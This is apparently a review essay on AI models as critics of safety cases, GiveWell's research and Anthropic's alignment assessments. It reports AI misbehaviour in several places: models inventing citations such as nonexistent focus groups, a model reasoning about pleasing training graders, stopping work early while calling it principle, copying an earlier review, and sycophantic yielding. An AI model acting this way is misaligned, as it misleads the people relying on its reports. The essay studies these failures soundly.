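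Human lists are also an imperfect standard. One claim about the collider was that a signal would arrive in less than 100 microseconds, and one human defeater was that the signal might be too slow, "i.e. not less than 100 microseconds". This only negates the claim, but a model that produced the same sentence would have scored a match.

### Showing the objections to working engineers

It is more informative to ask a safety case's developers whether they learn anything from an objection. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) used an AI model to generate 171 defeaters for two industrial cases, one for the collider's protection system and the other for a car's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The developers of the two cases confirmed that 25% of the defeaters were reasonable doubts or real errors.

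In a talk also titled *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger (2025) reported that three reviewers had assessed the 171 defeaters. They found that about 52% gave concrete information on what the flaw was, where it was in the argument and why it mattered. One of these described the cruise control case's failure to consider incorrect sensor inputs and identified the claim about test objectives that this threatened. A defeater would be useless if it only raised the possibility that some unconsidered factor might undermine some claim, because that is true of every safety case.

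Only about 5% of the defeaters were too irrelevant or incoherent to fix. If the developers confirmed 25% as real problems, about 70% fell into neither group. An engineer who uses such a tool will therefore spend a lot of time reviewing objections that make sense but don't lead to any changes.

Eight practitioners also tried the tool while working on safety cases. They added about 32% of its defeaters to their cases and found it especially useful as a check after their own first pass. About 23% of the defeaters came only from the humans, and about 30% came only from the model.

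This is the best evidence so far that an AI critic can help people who write safety cases. But it comes from eight people, and an engineer who adds a defeater to a case has only judged that the doubt is worth recording. Several of Viger's collaborators work for Critical Systems Labs, which has since built the feature into its software for writing safety cases, so an independent test would be useful.

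### Four models and a formal checklist

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had AI models carry out a complete review. They took four criteria from the standard for Goal Structuring Notation, the most common way to draw safety cases:

1. Can a reader follow how each claim connects to its evidence?
2. Is the structure sound, with no circular arguments and no claims left without support?
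3. Is the wording complete and unambiguous?
4. Do the premises, taken together, justify the conclusion?

The standard lists the criteria in order of difficulty. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash applied each criterion to four published safety cases, including one for a pump that gives patients painkillers and one for part of Baidu's self-driving software. The team tried three versions of the prompt and ran each combination five times, producing 960 reviews.

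The models mostly gave generic advice when simply asked to apply a criterion. GPT-4o averaged about 4.4 for usefulness on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Step-by-step instructions and an example of a finished review improved its average to about 3.1. DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging about 2.7 with the same prompt.

In the pump case, two different claims had the label G3. One was that the designers had dealt with the risk of giving too much of the drug, and it had no evidence under it. DeepSeek-R1 flagged the missing evidence and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged it too, but also reported that the other G3, about giving too little of the drug, lacked support, even though that claim had evidence under it.

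All four models missed some unsupported claims, although the cases had at most 76 nodes. A short conventional program could list every claim with nothing under it. Using an AI critic for this check therefore makes little sense, except perhaps when the safety case is plain prose and nobody has drawn it as a tree.

The models did worse on the criteria that take judgement. When checking the wording, they often criticised references to outside documents they had not been given. Yu and colleagues present a defeater from DeepSeek-R1's review of the Baidu case as a good example, but even this one only raises the possibility that the operating logs may not support two claims if the logs aren't comprehensive. The same objection applies to any logs, and the model would have had to read them to make a more specific one.

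The models also graded each case from 1 to 5. Their average grades were similar, mostly around 3, but they gave the better grades to different cases. In 9 of 12 comparisons, their grades agreed less often than chance would predict. A user would have had little reason to trust a reassuring grade from any one model.

All four models came out in 2024 or early 2025, and the progress on scientific papers suggests that current ones would miss fewer flaws. Yu and colleagues also could not calculate precision or recall, because there is no public list of the true flaws in these cases, and better models would not change that. Two of the researchers agreed on guidelines, and then one rated all 960 reviews.

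### How much experts disagree

Relying on one person's ratings would be less of a problem if experts generally agreed about what makes a good defeater. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, checked this by comparing two reviewers' marks on Viger's data. The reviewers had marked how well each defeater explained what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. Each explanation got 2 if it was specific and reasonable, 1 if it was generic, and 0 if it was missing or unusable.

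They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is how often the two reviewers agreed and *p*ₑ is how often they would have agreed by chance, given how often each of them used each mark. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

For the cruise control case, the reviewers gave the same mark for "why" to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. But each of them gave a 2 to at least two-thirds of the defeaters, so they would have agreed 57% of the time by chance. Kappa was therefore −0.02. The highest kappa in either case was 0.44, for the marks on where the flaw was in the cruise control argument. This is unsurprising, since it is easier for two engineers to agree on whether a defeater names a part of the tree than on whether its reason is specific enough.

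Viger's figure of 52% could therefore have been quite different with other reviewers. The developers' confirmations and the practitioners' choices are more meaningful, because those people had to decide whether to change a document they were responsible for.

Rohlinger and colleagues tried to remove the disagreement by training a small program on the defeaters that both reviewers had marked alike. They report that its marks matched the human ones well, with an average score of 0.84 out of 1. But on the defeaters that had divided the reviewers, it gave the top mark in 169 of 184 ratings of "what" and "why", which makes it consistent but unable to filter out bad objections. Its kappa with each reviewer was close to zero for three of the four sets of ratings.

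Better records might help more than an automatic judge. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) surveys 46 papers and finds that engineers often record defeaters inconsistently and without their reasons. It proposes a standard card that states who or what raised the doubt, which part of the system it affects, why it matters and how the team resolved it. The card also preserves the arguments for rejecting a defeater. This would be especially useful with an AI critic, because an engineer who dismisses 100 objections in an afternoon will probably dismiss a few good ones, and a later reviewer could use the cards to find them.

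### The case against using AI critics

Graydon and Lehman, two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, doubt that using AI models to write or criticise safety cases makes systems safer. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), they surveyed 14 works on the subject and concluded that the studies "have not demonstrated efficacy".

Their first argument is about what the studies measured. Some studies quizzed a model about notations, although the answers are in manuals that anyone can find online. Others checked whether a model could reproduce what people had already written, such as the defeaters for 58 statements about the collider. Even a perfect score would show only that the model can repeat a human list, and it might do so from memory, because the examples were published before the models finished training. The examples were also small academic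 ones, far simpler than what an aircraft manufacturer has to produce.

Graydon and Lehman also question whether the objections add anything to ordinary safety engineering. Many published defeaters are equipment failures, such as a loss of power. Engineers already look for those in a hazard analysis, well before anyone writes the safety argument.

Their most serious argument is that a model changes the engineer's job from thinking of objections to checking a list of them. The thinking is the hard part of a safety case, and nobody knows how well people do the checking. Even if the model's list is better than the engineer's, the two together could do worse than the engineer once did alone, because the engineer now sorts suggestions instead of studying the system.

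Finally, they ask what baseline an AI critic should have to beat. One candidate is a checklist of common defeater patterns, which researchers could write for people to use if models have learned such patterns. A checklist costs almost nothing and carries no risk of hallucinated details, such as a sensor that the car doesn't have.

Viger's study with practitioners partly answers this. The engineers chose which of the tool's objections to put in their own safety cases, rather than scoring it against an old list. The tool found some objections that the humans had not, which copying a human list cannot explain.

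The talk doesn't compare engineers who used the tool with engineers who had a checklist or spent the same extra time thinking, and either group might have found the additional defeaters too. It also doesn't show whether people searched less thoroughly because they expected the tool to help. Nobody has followed a system into use to see whether the added defeaters prevented an accident, which would take years and be hard to prove even then.

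In experiments on text summaries, AI criticisms helped people find flaws, but those people had only minutes for each summary, while an engineer may spend months on a safety case.

A fairly small experiment could settle much of the dispute. Researchers could plant serious flaws in an unfamiliar safety case and randomly assign engineers to search it unaided, with a checklist or with an AI critic, then test how well each group understood the system. Until someone does this, Graydon and Lehman are right to call AI tools for safety arguments experimental, though their survey also gives no evidence that the tools do harm.

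### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and check too little oneself. In a safety review, it can lead an engineer to accept a false objection because it sounds authoritative. It can also lead the engineer to stop looking for flaws after reading the model's list of objections, which is more dangerous because flaws missing from the list then go unnoticed.

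Viger argues that invented flaws are a fairly safe kind of error because the false doubt they create leads, at worst, to too much caution. By contrast, a model that wrongly assures an engineer that the car's infrared sensors work at night creates false confidence.

In eliminative argumentation, engineers become more confident in a safety case as they eliminate its defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. If a model supplies 100 defeaters that are easy to answer and the team answers them all, the case looks much stronger, even if nobody has thought of the doubt that matters. Gohar and colleagues warn that teams could use poorly documented defeaters to "project false confidence".

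Robin Bloomfield, a professor at City St George's, University of London, has worked on safety cases for decades. For *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* (2025), he had ChatGPT and Gemini list defeaters for the same engineering report. Their lists overlapped on the main risks, but Gemini also questioned the logic and scope of the safety argument, while ChatGPT raised problems such as a lack of version control. Neither found the defeater Bloomfield judged to be key, though they did find the general class it belonged to.

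Bloomfield found the exchange useful for understanding the system and valued the second opinion he got from using two models. He also called it "somewhat addictive" and warned that it "can displace actual thinking effort". He applied Pólya's proofreading formula to lists of about 40 defeaters and estimated a total of about 70. He considered the estimate little more than a hint, partly because the two models were trained on similar data and were therefore not independent.

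A vague objection can still lead an expert to a specific flaw. Bloomfield already knew the key defeater and could recognise its class in the list. A less experienced engineer might have given a general reply and moved on. AI critics may therefore help experts more than beginners, who are more likely to need help.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) suggest testing people's understanding directly as a partial remedy. A safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, because they could not have written it otherwise, but AI can now produce a coherent safety case that no one understands. Under the proposal, the person who approves a system would have to show that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict what would follow from a change, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

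The team wrote such tests for its imaginary robotics company but did not try them on anyone. Requiring a decision-maker to challenge the argument seems especially useful here, because someone who has to raise their own objections before seeing the model's can't leave all the work to the model. The practitioners in Viger's study also found the tool most useful after a first pass.

### What human critics say about frontier AI cases

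Safety engineers criticise the overall approach of the safety cases that people have sketched for frontier AI, as well as individual claims in them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, from the University of York, gives the fullest criticism. It objects that these cases usually begin when the model is finished. An aircraft's safety depends on careful decisions throughout its design as well as on successful test flights. In a frontier AI case, by contrast, the evidence that a model is safe tends to be that testers looked for dangerous behaviour and found none.

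They also find faults in the arguments themselves. In the AI Security Institute's template for a cyber inability case, one claim is that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. The template places evidence directly under this claim without explaining why that evidence is enough. The York researchers fear that such documents could become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made.

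Some AI safety researchers reject the approach more broadly. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases harm developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues have suggested that a developer might stop testing as soon as it has one compelling case. The York researchers reply that this misreads the practice, since engineers in established industries gather evidence for a safety case throughout development and keep revising the case until the system is retired. This defends safety cases well in those industries, but both criticisms still apply to a developer that writes one only at launch.

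An AI critic that attacks one node at a time would have difficulty making these criticisms. The prompt that Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues used asks for a defeater to each claim, inference and piece of evidence in the tree, but the complaint that nobody considered safety while choosing the training data concerns a branch missing from the tree. CoDefeater was also weakest on what authors had left unstated, and critics of scientific papers had trouble with omissions too. A user could ask the model separately what a complete case should contain and compare the answer with the tree, or give the model the York criticisms as a checklist.

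No published study appears to have tested AI critics on a safety case for a frontier AI model. In the nearest equivalent, Anthropic has had Claude review the company's assessments of new models. One reason for the lack of studies is that there is little to test critics on. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier developers do not offer their customers safety cases to build on, and published safety case sketches leave out the test records that a critic would need to find an undermining defeater.

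DeepMind's safety case on scheming would be a good place to start, because people have already reviewed it and listed defeaters. Researchers could give the case to several AI critics without the human review, then ask DeepMind's staff to judge every objection, including those that no human had raised. The models would need to have finished training before the review came out, or they might reproduce its defeaters from their training data.

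## GiveWell's trial of AI red teaming on its own research

The charity evaluator GiveWell tried AI critics on analyses that help it direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Most experiments on safety cases, by contrast, used published examples, so no decision depended on whether the AI critic was right. GiveWell published the models' objections along with its own verdicts on them, providing one of the most detailed public records of an organisation using AI to look for flaws in its own reasoning.

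A GiveWell analysis is much like a safety case. It is an argument that a health programme does enough good for its cost, and it rests on medical trials, surveys and a spreadsheet of assumptions. For bed nets, the assumptions include how long a net lasts and how many families would have got one without the programme.

### How the trial worked

Between May and September 2025, GiveWell tested Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro on six of its grantmaking areas. At first, staff simply gave a model a published report and asked for criticisms. The model often repeated concerns from the report, raised academic points that would not affect the result, or exaggerated speculative ones. After some trial and error, GiveWell settled on this procedure:

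1. ChatGPT's Deep Research feature searched the academic literature and wrote a summary of 15 to 20 pages.
2. Staff gave a model the summary, the published report and internal documents, such as grant approvals and transcripts of calls with experts.
3. The model listed 20 to 30 possible objections and cut them to 15, after checking whether the report already covered each one and judging how much it could change the programme's cost-effectiveness.
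4. Researchers who knew the programme picked out the objections worth investigating.

The prompt also included questions meant to produce less obvious ideas, such as what reasons people in the target community would give for why the programme won't work. GiveWell doesn't know which parts of the prompt helped, because it did not test them separately. The novelty check reduced repetition but did not end it. Demanding many citations at the start made the objections worse, so staff asked for sources later, and only for objections that looked credible.

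### What the models found

GiveWell considered ChatGPT 5 Pro the most consistently useful of the three models. Its staff picked out these numbers of objections in each area:

| Area | Objections listed | Worth investigating | New to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | About 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment of acute malnutrition | About 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment | About 15 | 3 | 2 |
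| Malaria vaccines | About 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | Three separate lists | 3 | 0 |
| Insecticide-treated bed nets | About 15 | 3 | 1 |

One of the best objections concerned GiveWell's model of malnutrition treatment, which compared children's weight when they entered a programme with their weight when they left. A child's measured weight varies with hydration, time of day and weighing errors, and programmes admit children when their measured weight is low. Suppose a programme admits children under 7 kilograms, and a child who usually weighs 7.1 is dehydrated and weighs 6.9. A few weeks later the child weighs 7.1 again and seems to have gained 200 grams, even if the treatment did nothing. GiveWell agreed that this effect, called regression to the mean, probably inflated its estimate, and it began looking for other ways to model the treatment. But it noted that its model also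 left out some benefits, such as antibiotics and medical referrals.

For bed nets, the AI suggested that better housing might explain some of the fall in malaria that people credit to nets. The objection doesn't obviously apply as stated, because GiveWell's estimate relies heavily on randomised trials, where better housing should protect people with and without new nets alike. But it led staff to a broader concern that older trials may not reflect current conditions. Of the 23 studies in GiveWell's main source on nets, 18 took place before 2000, and houses, mosquitoes and bedtimes have changed since then. GiveWell plans to review whether it adjusts enough for those changes.

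The models also invented evidence. One objection was that free chlorine dispensers might make local officials less willing to invest in piped water. The AI cited 2024 focus groups in Kenya and Malawi, but could not substantiate them when staff asked, and a quick search found no trace of them. The citation made the problem seem much better established than it was. GiveWell still considered the worry plausible and plans to ask officials about it, so a reviewer who rejected every objection with a false citation would have missed it.

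Other mistakes were easier for insiders to spot. The models' output included criticisms of data sources that GiveWell doesn't use, and a claim that a problem "could reduce cost-effectiveness by 15-25%" with no calculation to support the figure. An outsider could not easily have told which objections were based on a misunderstanding.

### The cost of a useful objection

Staff spent about 75 minutes on each report: 15 minutes collecting documents and running the prompts, and an hour reviewing the results. GiveWell found about 15% of the objections useful. A list of 15 would therefore contain a little over two useful objections, or one for about every 33 minutes of staff time. By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that newer models had raised the share to about 30%. That would mean four or five useful objections per list, or one for about every 17 minutes.

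These figures leave out the time needed to investigate an objection, which may show that it doesn't matter. They also count concerns that GiveWell already had. Only 6 of the 17 objections in the table were new, about one per report, so each new one took at least 75 minutes.

The prompt also fixed the number of objections, so GiveWell's 15% useful share partly reflects how many it asked for. If a report has three problems worth raising, a critic that has to list 15 objections can reach at most 20%, even if it finds all three. The longest of the single lists, on malnutrition, had the lowest useful share, about 8%.

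A user could instead set a maximum number of objections and tell the model that it may stop early or report nothing. That would probably save time on well-researched programmes, but the model might leave out an unusual but correct objection. GiveWell's prompt asked for the model's confidence in each objection, so GiveWell could check whether the model was more confident in the useful ones. If so, staff could read the objections in order of confidence and stop when the quality dropped.

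### Comparison with human red teams

GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024) describes a much larger effort by human researchers. In 2023, about five researchers worked full-time for two weeks on each of four charities, with help from colleagues and outside experts. They found 14 issues, four of which GiveWell classed as mistakes it should already have fixed. At 40 hours a week, the core team worked about 1,600 hours, or more than 110 per issue.

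The AI's objections were far cheaper than the human ones but had much smaller effects. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* estimates that in 2024 the human objections led to about $37 million in grants that GiveWell would not otherwise have made and prevented about $20 million in others, out of about $340 million. GiveWell doesn't currently expect AI red teaming to cause major changes in its grants.

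Most of the $57 million came from checking death rates against several sources. For example, in the Nigerian states where one charity worked, a United Nations group's estimates of child mortality were 35–40% higher than those GiveWell had used. Finding this kind of flaw requires comparing spreadsheet figures with outside data, and the AI tools in the trial could not work well with GiveWell's large spreadsheets.

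The human reviewers also missed issues. After they finished, GiveWell received feedback that its main evidence on vitamin A supplements showed signs of publication bias, which occurs when studies with positive results are more likely to be published.

The AI was most useful where GiveWell had done the least research. On syphilis, it pointed to studies that staff had not yet read, although staff later found others it had missed. On bed nets, which GiveWell has studied for years, it rarely raised anything new. A 75-minute check therefore makes the most sense for a programme that would otherwise get no red teaming.

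A written checklist might produce some of the same objections as the AI trial. Alex, a GiveWell researcher, wrote notes with Claude's help on how to red team the syphilis programme. One question in the notes is whether GiveWell has accounted for false positives in the tests, which is also one of the two "new" syphilis objections from the trial. The notes are undated, but if they came first, staff could have reached this objection without the trial. Graydon and Lehman raised a similar doubt about safety cases when they asked whether AI critics do better than a list of common flaws.

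The notes also warn that red teaming tends to look for bad news, although it would be useful to learn that GiveWell is spending too little on a programme. The human exercise did find such cases, since it added more grants than it removed. But nearly all 17 objections from the AI trial were reasons why a programme might do less good than GiveWell thought. An easy improvement would be to ask separately how the estimate might be too low.

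### Was the workflow at fault?

Todd, in *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, argued that the models were good enough and that GiveWell had used them badly. In Todd's view, a single prompt with a large pile of documents leads a model to lose track of context and invent evidence. Todd built an alternative with six stages, each run by one or more AI agents:

1. A decomposer splits the report into separate questions.
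2. Investigators each take one question, with a note on the data GiveWell uses and the adjustments it has already made.
3. A verifier checks every citation and factual claim.
4. A quantifier runs code on GiveWell's spreadsheet to calculate how much an objection could change the result.
5. A pair of agents challenges the remaining objections.
6. A synthesiser puts together the final report.

On water chlorination, the investigators produced 31 objections. The verifier passed 30 of them, and the adversarial pair passed 28 of those. Todd reported this as a success rate of about 90%, with no invented citations. The whole run cost about $30.

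This 90% is not comparable with GiveWell's 15%. GiveWell's figure is the share of objections that its researchers found useful, while Todd's is the share that passed Todd's own AI filters. Todd acknowledged that the filters might be too lenient. In a later run on bed nets, where GiveWell's staff had found the AI least helpful, 100% of the objections passed. The filters may be good at checking whether evidence supports an objection, but they don't seem to measure whether an expert would learn anything useful from it.

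Adding more agents does not reliably remove invented flaws either. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that more than 80 AI agents unanimously agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a security flaw, even though some of them had been assigned to attack the finding. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

The quantifier is probably Todd's most valuable addition, because it replaces a made-up percentage with a calculation that staff can check. But the calculation still depends on a good estimate of how far the assumption is off. A spreadsheet can show the effect of 20% fewer families using chlorine, but it can't show whether 20% is realistic.

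GiveWell replied that it had since built its own multi-agent system, which performed better than the original method. Most of the agents play different characters, and a few check quality. The reported improvement supports Todd's view that the workflow matters, but GiveWell gave no figures. In a podcast recorded in August 2026, GiveWell said that an AI model with human oversight could catch errors in its cost-effectiveness models, but that AI criticism of its research had had "more limited success". A GiveWell staff member had earlier expected a first AI pass to be worthwhile in almost all cases by the end of 2026.

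Another reader pointed out that Todd had used Claude while the GiveWell results came from GPT, so the difference in results could be due to the choice of model. Todd answered that any decent model would have produced the same result, but he did not report testing this.

### Flaws the models may have read about

GiveWell's staff had already thought of 11 of the 17 objections, but had left them out of the documents they gave the models. GiveWell took this as evidence that AI can find real problems. A reader objected that the same points might have been in the models' training data, perhaps in a comment that GiveWell's staff had posted online. GiveWell replied that these points did not appear in its public writing either.

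That makes it unlikely that the models were copying GiveWell, but they could have learned some of the points elsewhere. For example, one objection was that chlorine can react with organic matter to form harmful byproducts, which the World Health Organization's drinking water guidelines discuss. Such a reminder is useful to a grantmaker even if the model learned it from published work, but it is weaker evidence that a model could find flaws in a plan for something new that has no literature.

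Contamination is a bigger problem for Todd's test, because the pipeline's source materials included the AI objections that GiveWell had published. One of the four critical findings Todd listed was that the parasite *Cryptosporidium* resists chlorine. GiveWell's AI output had already raised this objection, though without a verified source or a link to the spreadsheet. The pipeline may have improved the objection, but the finding cannot count as an independent discovery.

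### A test that could settle the dispute

A fair test would use six new, unpublished GiveWell reports. Before running any AI, staff would privately write down their own concerns. ChatGPT and Claude would each criticise every report twice, once with GiveWell's original prompt and once with Todd's pipeline, giving at most 15 objections each time. Staff would then rate all the objections, presented in a common format, without knowing which system had produced them.

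If both models did much better with the pipeline, Todd would be right about the workflow. If Claude did better than ChatGPT with either method, the choice of model would explain at least part of Todd's result. Rating the test's 24 lists would take 24 hours, at an hour per list. GiveWell could spare that time, since it spends more than 70,000 hours a year on research.

The test should also include researchers who spend the same 75 minutes reading the literature themselves. When a reader asked about this alternative, a GiveWell staff member replied that they had not rigorously compared the two. The staff member's impression was that AI criticism was worth the time for syphilis and family planning, but not for bed nets or vaccinations.

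### How the request changes the criticism

GiveWell prompted the model to find flaws, and a model primed to find flaws may report them in sound work. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, tested this with Claude models that keep notes between conversations. In the first conversation, a user described a setback, such as a failed exam, and complained that it came from being reassured instead of corrected. The model could save a note about this before assessing 40 sound arguments in a new conversation.

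Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 1% of the sound arguments without the note and about 60% with it. For three of the other four models, the rate also rose from 4% or less to at least 46%. Another Claude model scored the answers, so the exact figures may be off, but the increases are too large to dismiss.

GiveWell's prompt asked for flaws far more directly than these notes did. The trial didn't include a report that experts considered sound, so nobody can say how many of the bad objections arose because the prompt asked for flaws. Someone who often asks an assistant for harsh criticism should probably turn off its memory before using it to review a document.

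Studies of code and chip design have found the same tendency. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models and found that they often rejected correct code and that more elaborate prompts could make this worse. The AI reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* (2026) rarely missed bugs in chip designs but routinely rejected correct ones. Asking for reasoning before the verdict helped more than anything else the researchers tried.

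Detailed instructions don't always have this effect, though. When Zubeldia and colleagues ran critics on unaltered astrophysics papers, their long prompt lowered GPT-5.5's share of false objections from 8.7% to 3.4% but raised Claude's from 1.0% to 5.2%. On machine-learning papers, the long prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false objections from 12 to 9, but their share rose because its total objections fell proportionally more, from 131 to 69. An author who wanted to waste less time on false alarms would still have preferred the list from the long prompt.

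A request for kindness can cause the opposite error by encouraging sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Liang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 missed 22% of the errors in a user's mathematics after a conversation in which the user had asked for comfort, compared with 16% without that request. Asking for rigour had a much larger effect.

Flattering AI feedback doesn't always lead to worse work. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people revised their writing with AI assistants that ranged from objective to strongly sycophantic, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly. But these were everyday writing tasks, and a flattering critic could do more harm if it missed a mistake in the research behind a large grant.

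Sycophancy also complicates GiveWell's advice to treat red teaming as a dialogue. GiveWell found it useful to ask for evidence and push back on weak arguments. But if the model withdraws an objection when a researcher pushes back, the researcher may not be able to tell whether the objection was bad or the model gave in too easily. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) uses a method that could help, which is to show a model its original answer and the challenge side by side and ask which is more accurate. A researcher could do this in a new conversation, without revealing which side is theirs.

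A model's judgement of a text can also change when the prompt says who wrote it. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models make 192,000 assessments of short statements. The models' assessments agreed closely when the prompt named no source, but much less when it attributed the statement to another AI model or to a person of a particular nationality.

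Reputation can make a critic more lenient. In *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025), AI reviewers assessed the same manuscripts with and without information about the authors. Revealing the authors lowered recommendations to reject by about a quarter of the average rejection rate, or about 10 percentage points if that average were 40%. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) found that AI reviewers consistently favoured authors from highly ranked institutions.

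GiveWell could easily remove its name from a report before giving it to an AI critic, but the effects of writing style would be harder to remove. *Style over Substance?* (2026) rewrote research papers to sound more or less confident without changing their scientific content. This strongly affected AI reviewers' scores and substantially changed the arguments they raised. An organisation could run its critic on a confident and a cautious version of the same report, and have staff look closely at any serious objection raised to only one version.

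## Claude's reviews of Anthropic's alignment assessments

GiveWell asked AI models to argue against its reports. Anthropic asks Claude a narrower question, whether a draft of one of the company's safety documents fairly describes what its staff know.

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on tests and risks, with each major new model. In the card's alignment assessment, Anthropic judges whether the model pursues goals or behaves in ways that the company did not intend. Since the card for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic has had a Claude model review a near-final draft of the assessment, and has published the review alongside it.

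Few outsiders could do this review, because it depends on confidential records. The reviewing model can search many of Anthropic's internal Slack channels, where most discussion of the assessment takes place. It can also send other AI agents to investigate particular points.

### The review of Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes both the prompt and the review. The reviewer was Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Opus 4.8. Staff asked it to compare the draft assessment with their internal discussions and look for material misrepresentations, missing concerns or any other important shortfall, and told it not to look for typos.

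The prompt also set limits on what Anthropic would publish. The company did not want to reveal competitively sensitive information, draw attention to ways of misusing the model, or make claims it could not stand behind. It asked Mythos Preview for a short opinion that it could publish within these limits.

Mythos Preview judged the draft broadly accurate and candid, and found no false statements. It named three gaps:

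1. **No test for training-gaming.** Automated graders score a model's work during training. In roughly one training episode in a thousand, Opus 4.8 reasoned about how to please a grader by doing something other than what the task intended. The draft concluded that this habit had not affected the model's outward behaviour. Mythos Preview replied that no evaluation specifically tested for training-gaming, which means doing what will score well in training instead of what the task is for.
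2. **Scattered evidence on early stopping.** Opus 4.8 sometimes stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle. Evidence from inside the model suggested that it was aware of taking a shortcut. Mythos Preview wanted the draft to connect this evidence with the complaints from people who had tried the model.
3. **A claim that needed checking.** Mythos Preview asked the writers to confirm that a statement about late training rested on a check of the version they were releasing.

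The first gap matters most. In safety-case terms, it is an undercutting defeater, because Opus 4.8's good results on other tests may be accurate and still provide little evidence about training-gaming.

Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of training-gaming. It did not report changing the draft or running the check Mythos Preview had asked for. The published summary of findings still states that the speculation about graders "did not translate to more unwanted outward behavior", and the caveat comes two pages later, in the review.

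### A review that copied an earlier one

Mythos Preview needed an extra instruction before it wrote a fresh review. Without that instruction, it found material on Slack about Claude's review of the Opus 4.7 assessment and wrote a very similar review. This is anchoring, in which an earlier answer makes a later one more like it.

A copied review is misleading because it looks like new evidence. If the Opus 4.7 review had overlooked a type of problem, the copy would probably have overlooked it too. A reader of both system cards would then have counted two reviews that found no such problem, although the model had only searched properly once. Todd's test on GiveWell's research had a similar weakness, since the pipeline could read an earlier AI critic's objections.

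Anthropic added a note asking Mythos Preview not to read or rely on discussion of previous reviews, and listed places where it might come across "spoilers". Later cards describe a similar note. The model can still access the old reviews, so the note works only if the model follows it. Blocking the relevant channels would be more secure, but could hide real concerns that staff had raised in the same conversations. Neither method would help if a future reviewer had already seen the published reviews in its training data.

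### Five reviews compared

Anthropic used nearly the same prompt for its next four assessments. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with different safeguards, as are Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so each pair shares one card.

| Model assessed | Reviewer | Main reservations | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | No test for training-gaming; scattered evidence on early stopping; a claim to check | Anthropic agreed that it needed better measurements |
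| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | No account of problems fixed during development, or of why some results got worse; some details withheld | No changes reported; Anthropic found the review slightly too warm |
| Sonnet 5 | Mythos Preview | A pattern of shortcuts around approval; an incomplete account of areas that got worse; one gentle wording | Mythos Preview revised its review after talking to a person |
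| Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Nothing on how the model directs other AI agents; overconfidence understated | Revisions, and plans for new tests |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Two related incidents, one borderline result and some known blind spots left out | Anthropic explained the omissions |

In its review of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 assessment, Mythos Preview mistakenly wrote as though it were the model under assessment, referring to "my alignment properties". Anthropic pointed this out in a caption. Anthropic also judged the review a little more positive than Mythos Preview's own list of possible concerns warranted, but did not print that list with the review, so readers see only the more positive account. The two later reviews, by Mythos 5, state explicitly that the reviewer is a different model from the one assessed.

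Even in this review, Mythos Preview usefully disclosed that staff had expected some of the worse results, because they followed from decisions to improve other aspects of the model. The assessment reported the measurements but not the reasoning behind those decisions.

For Sonnet 5, Anthropic printed a second version of the review, which Mythos Preview wrote after a brief conversation with a person about what the section should cover. The first version contained two other concerns. One was that the draft left out two ways in which Sonnet 5 had become worse at following guidelines on messages to suicidal users, a topic Anthropic considers outside the scope of the alignment assessment. The other was that the draft included too little about the model leaking confidential information without being asked. Mythos Preview looked into this further and concluded that the overall rate of such leaks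 was no higher than in earlier models.

Both changes may have been right, though a leak rate that has not risen may still be high enough to discuss. Anthropic disclosed the changes, but an outsider can't tell how much Mythos Preview responded to evidence and how much it gave way to the person it was talking to. Publishing both versions in full would help. GiveWell's staff face the same uncertainty when they push back on an AI critic.

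The Sonnet 5 review is sometimes too vague to check. For example, Mythos Preview reported that the public wording of one passage was gentler than the internal version, and considered this within the authors' discretion, but did not identify the passage.

The review in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 had the clearest effect. Internal reports suggested that when Opus 5 directed other AI agents, it could pass their claims on to users without checking them. Mythos 5 found that the draft did not discuss this, understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later withdrew them, and had several inconsistencies between its summary and detailed sections.

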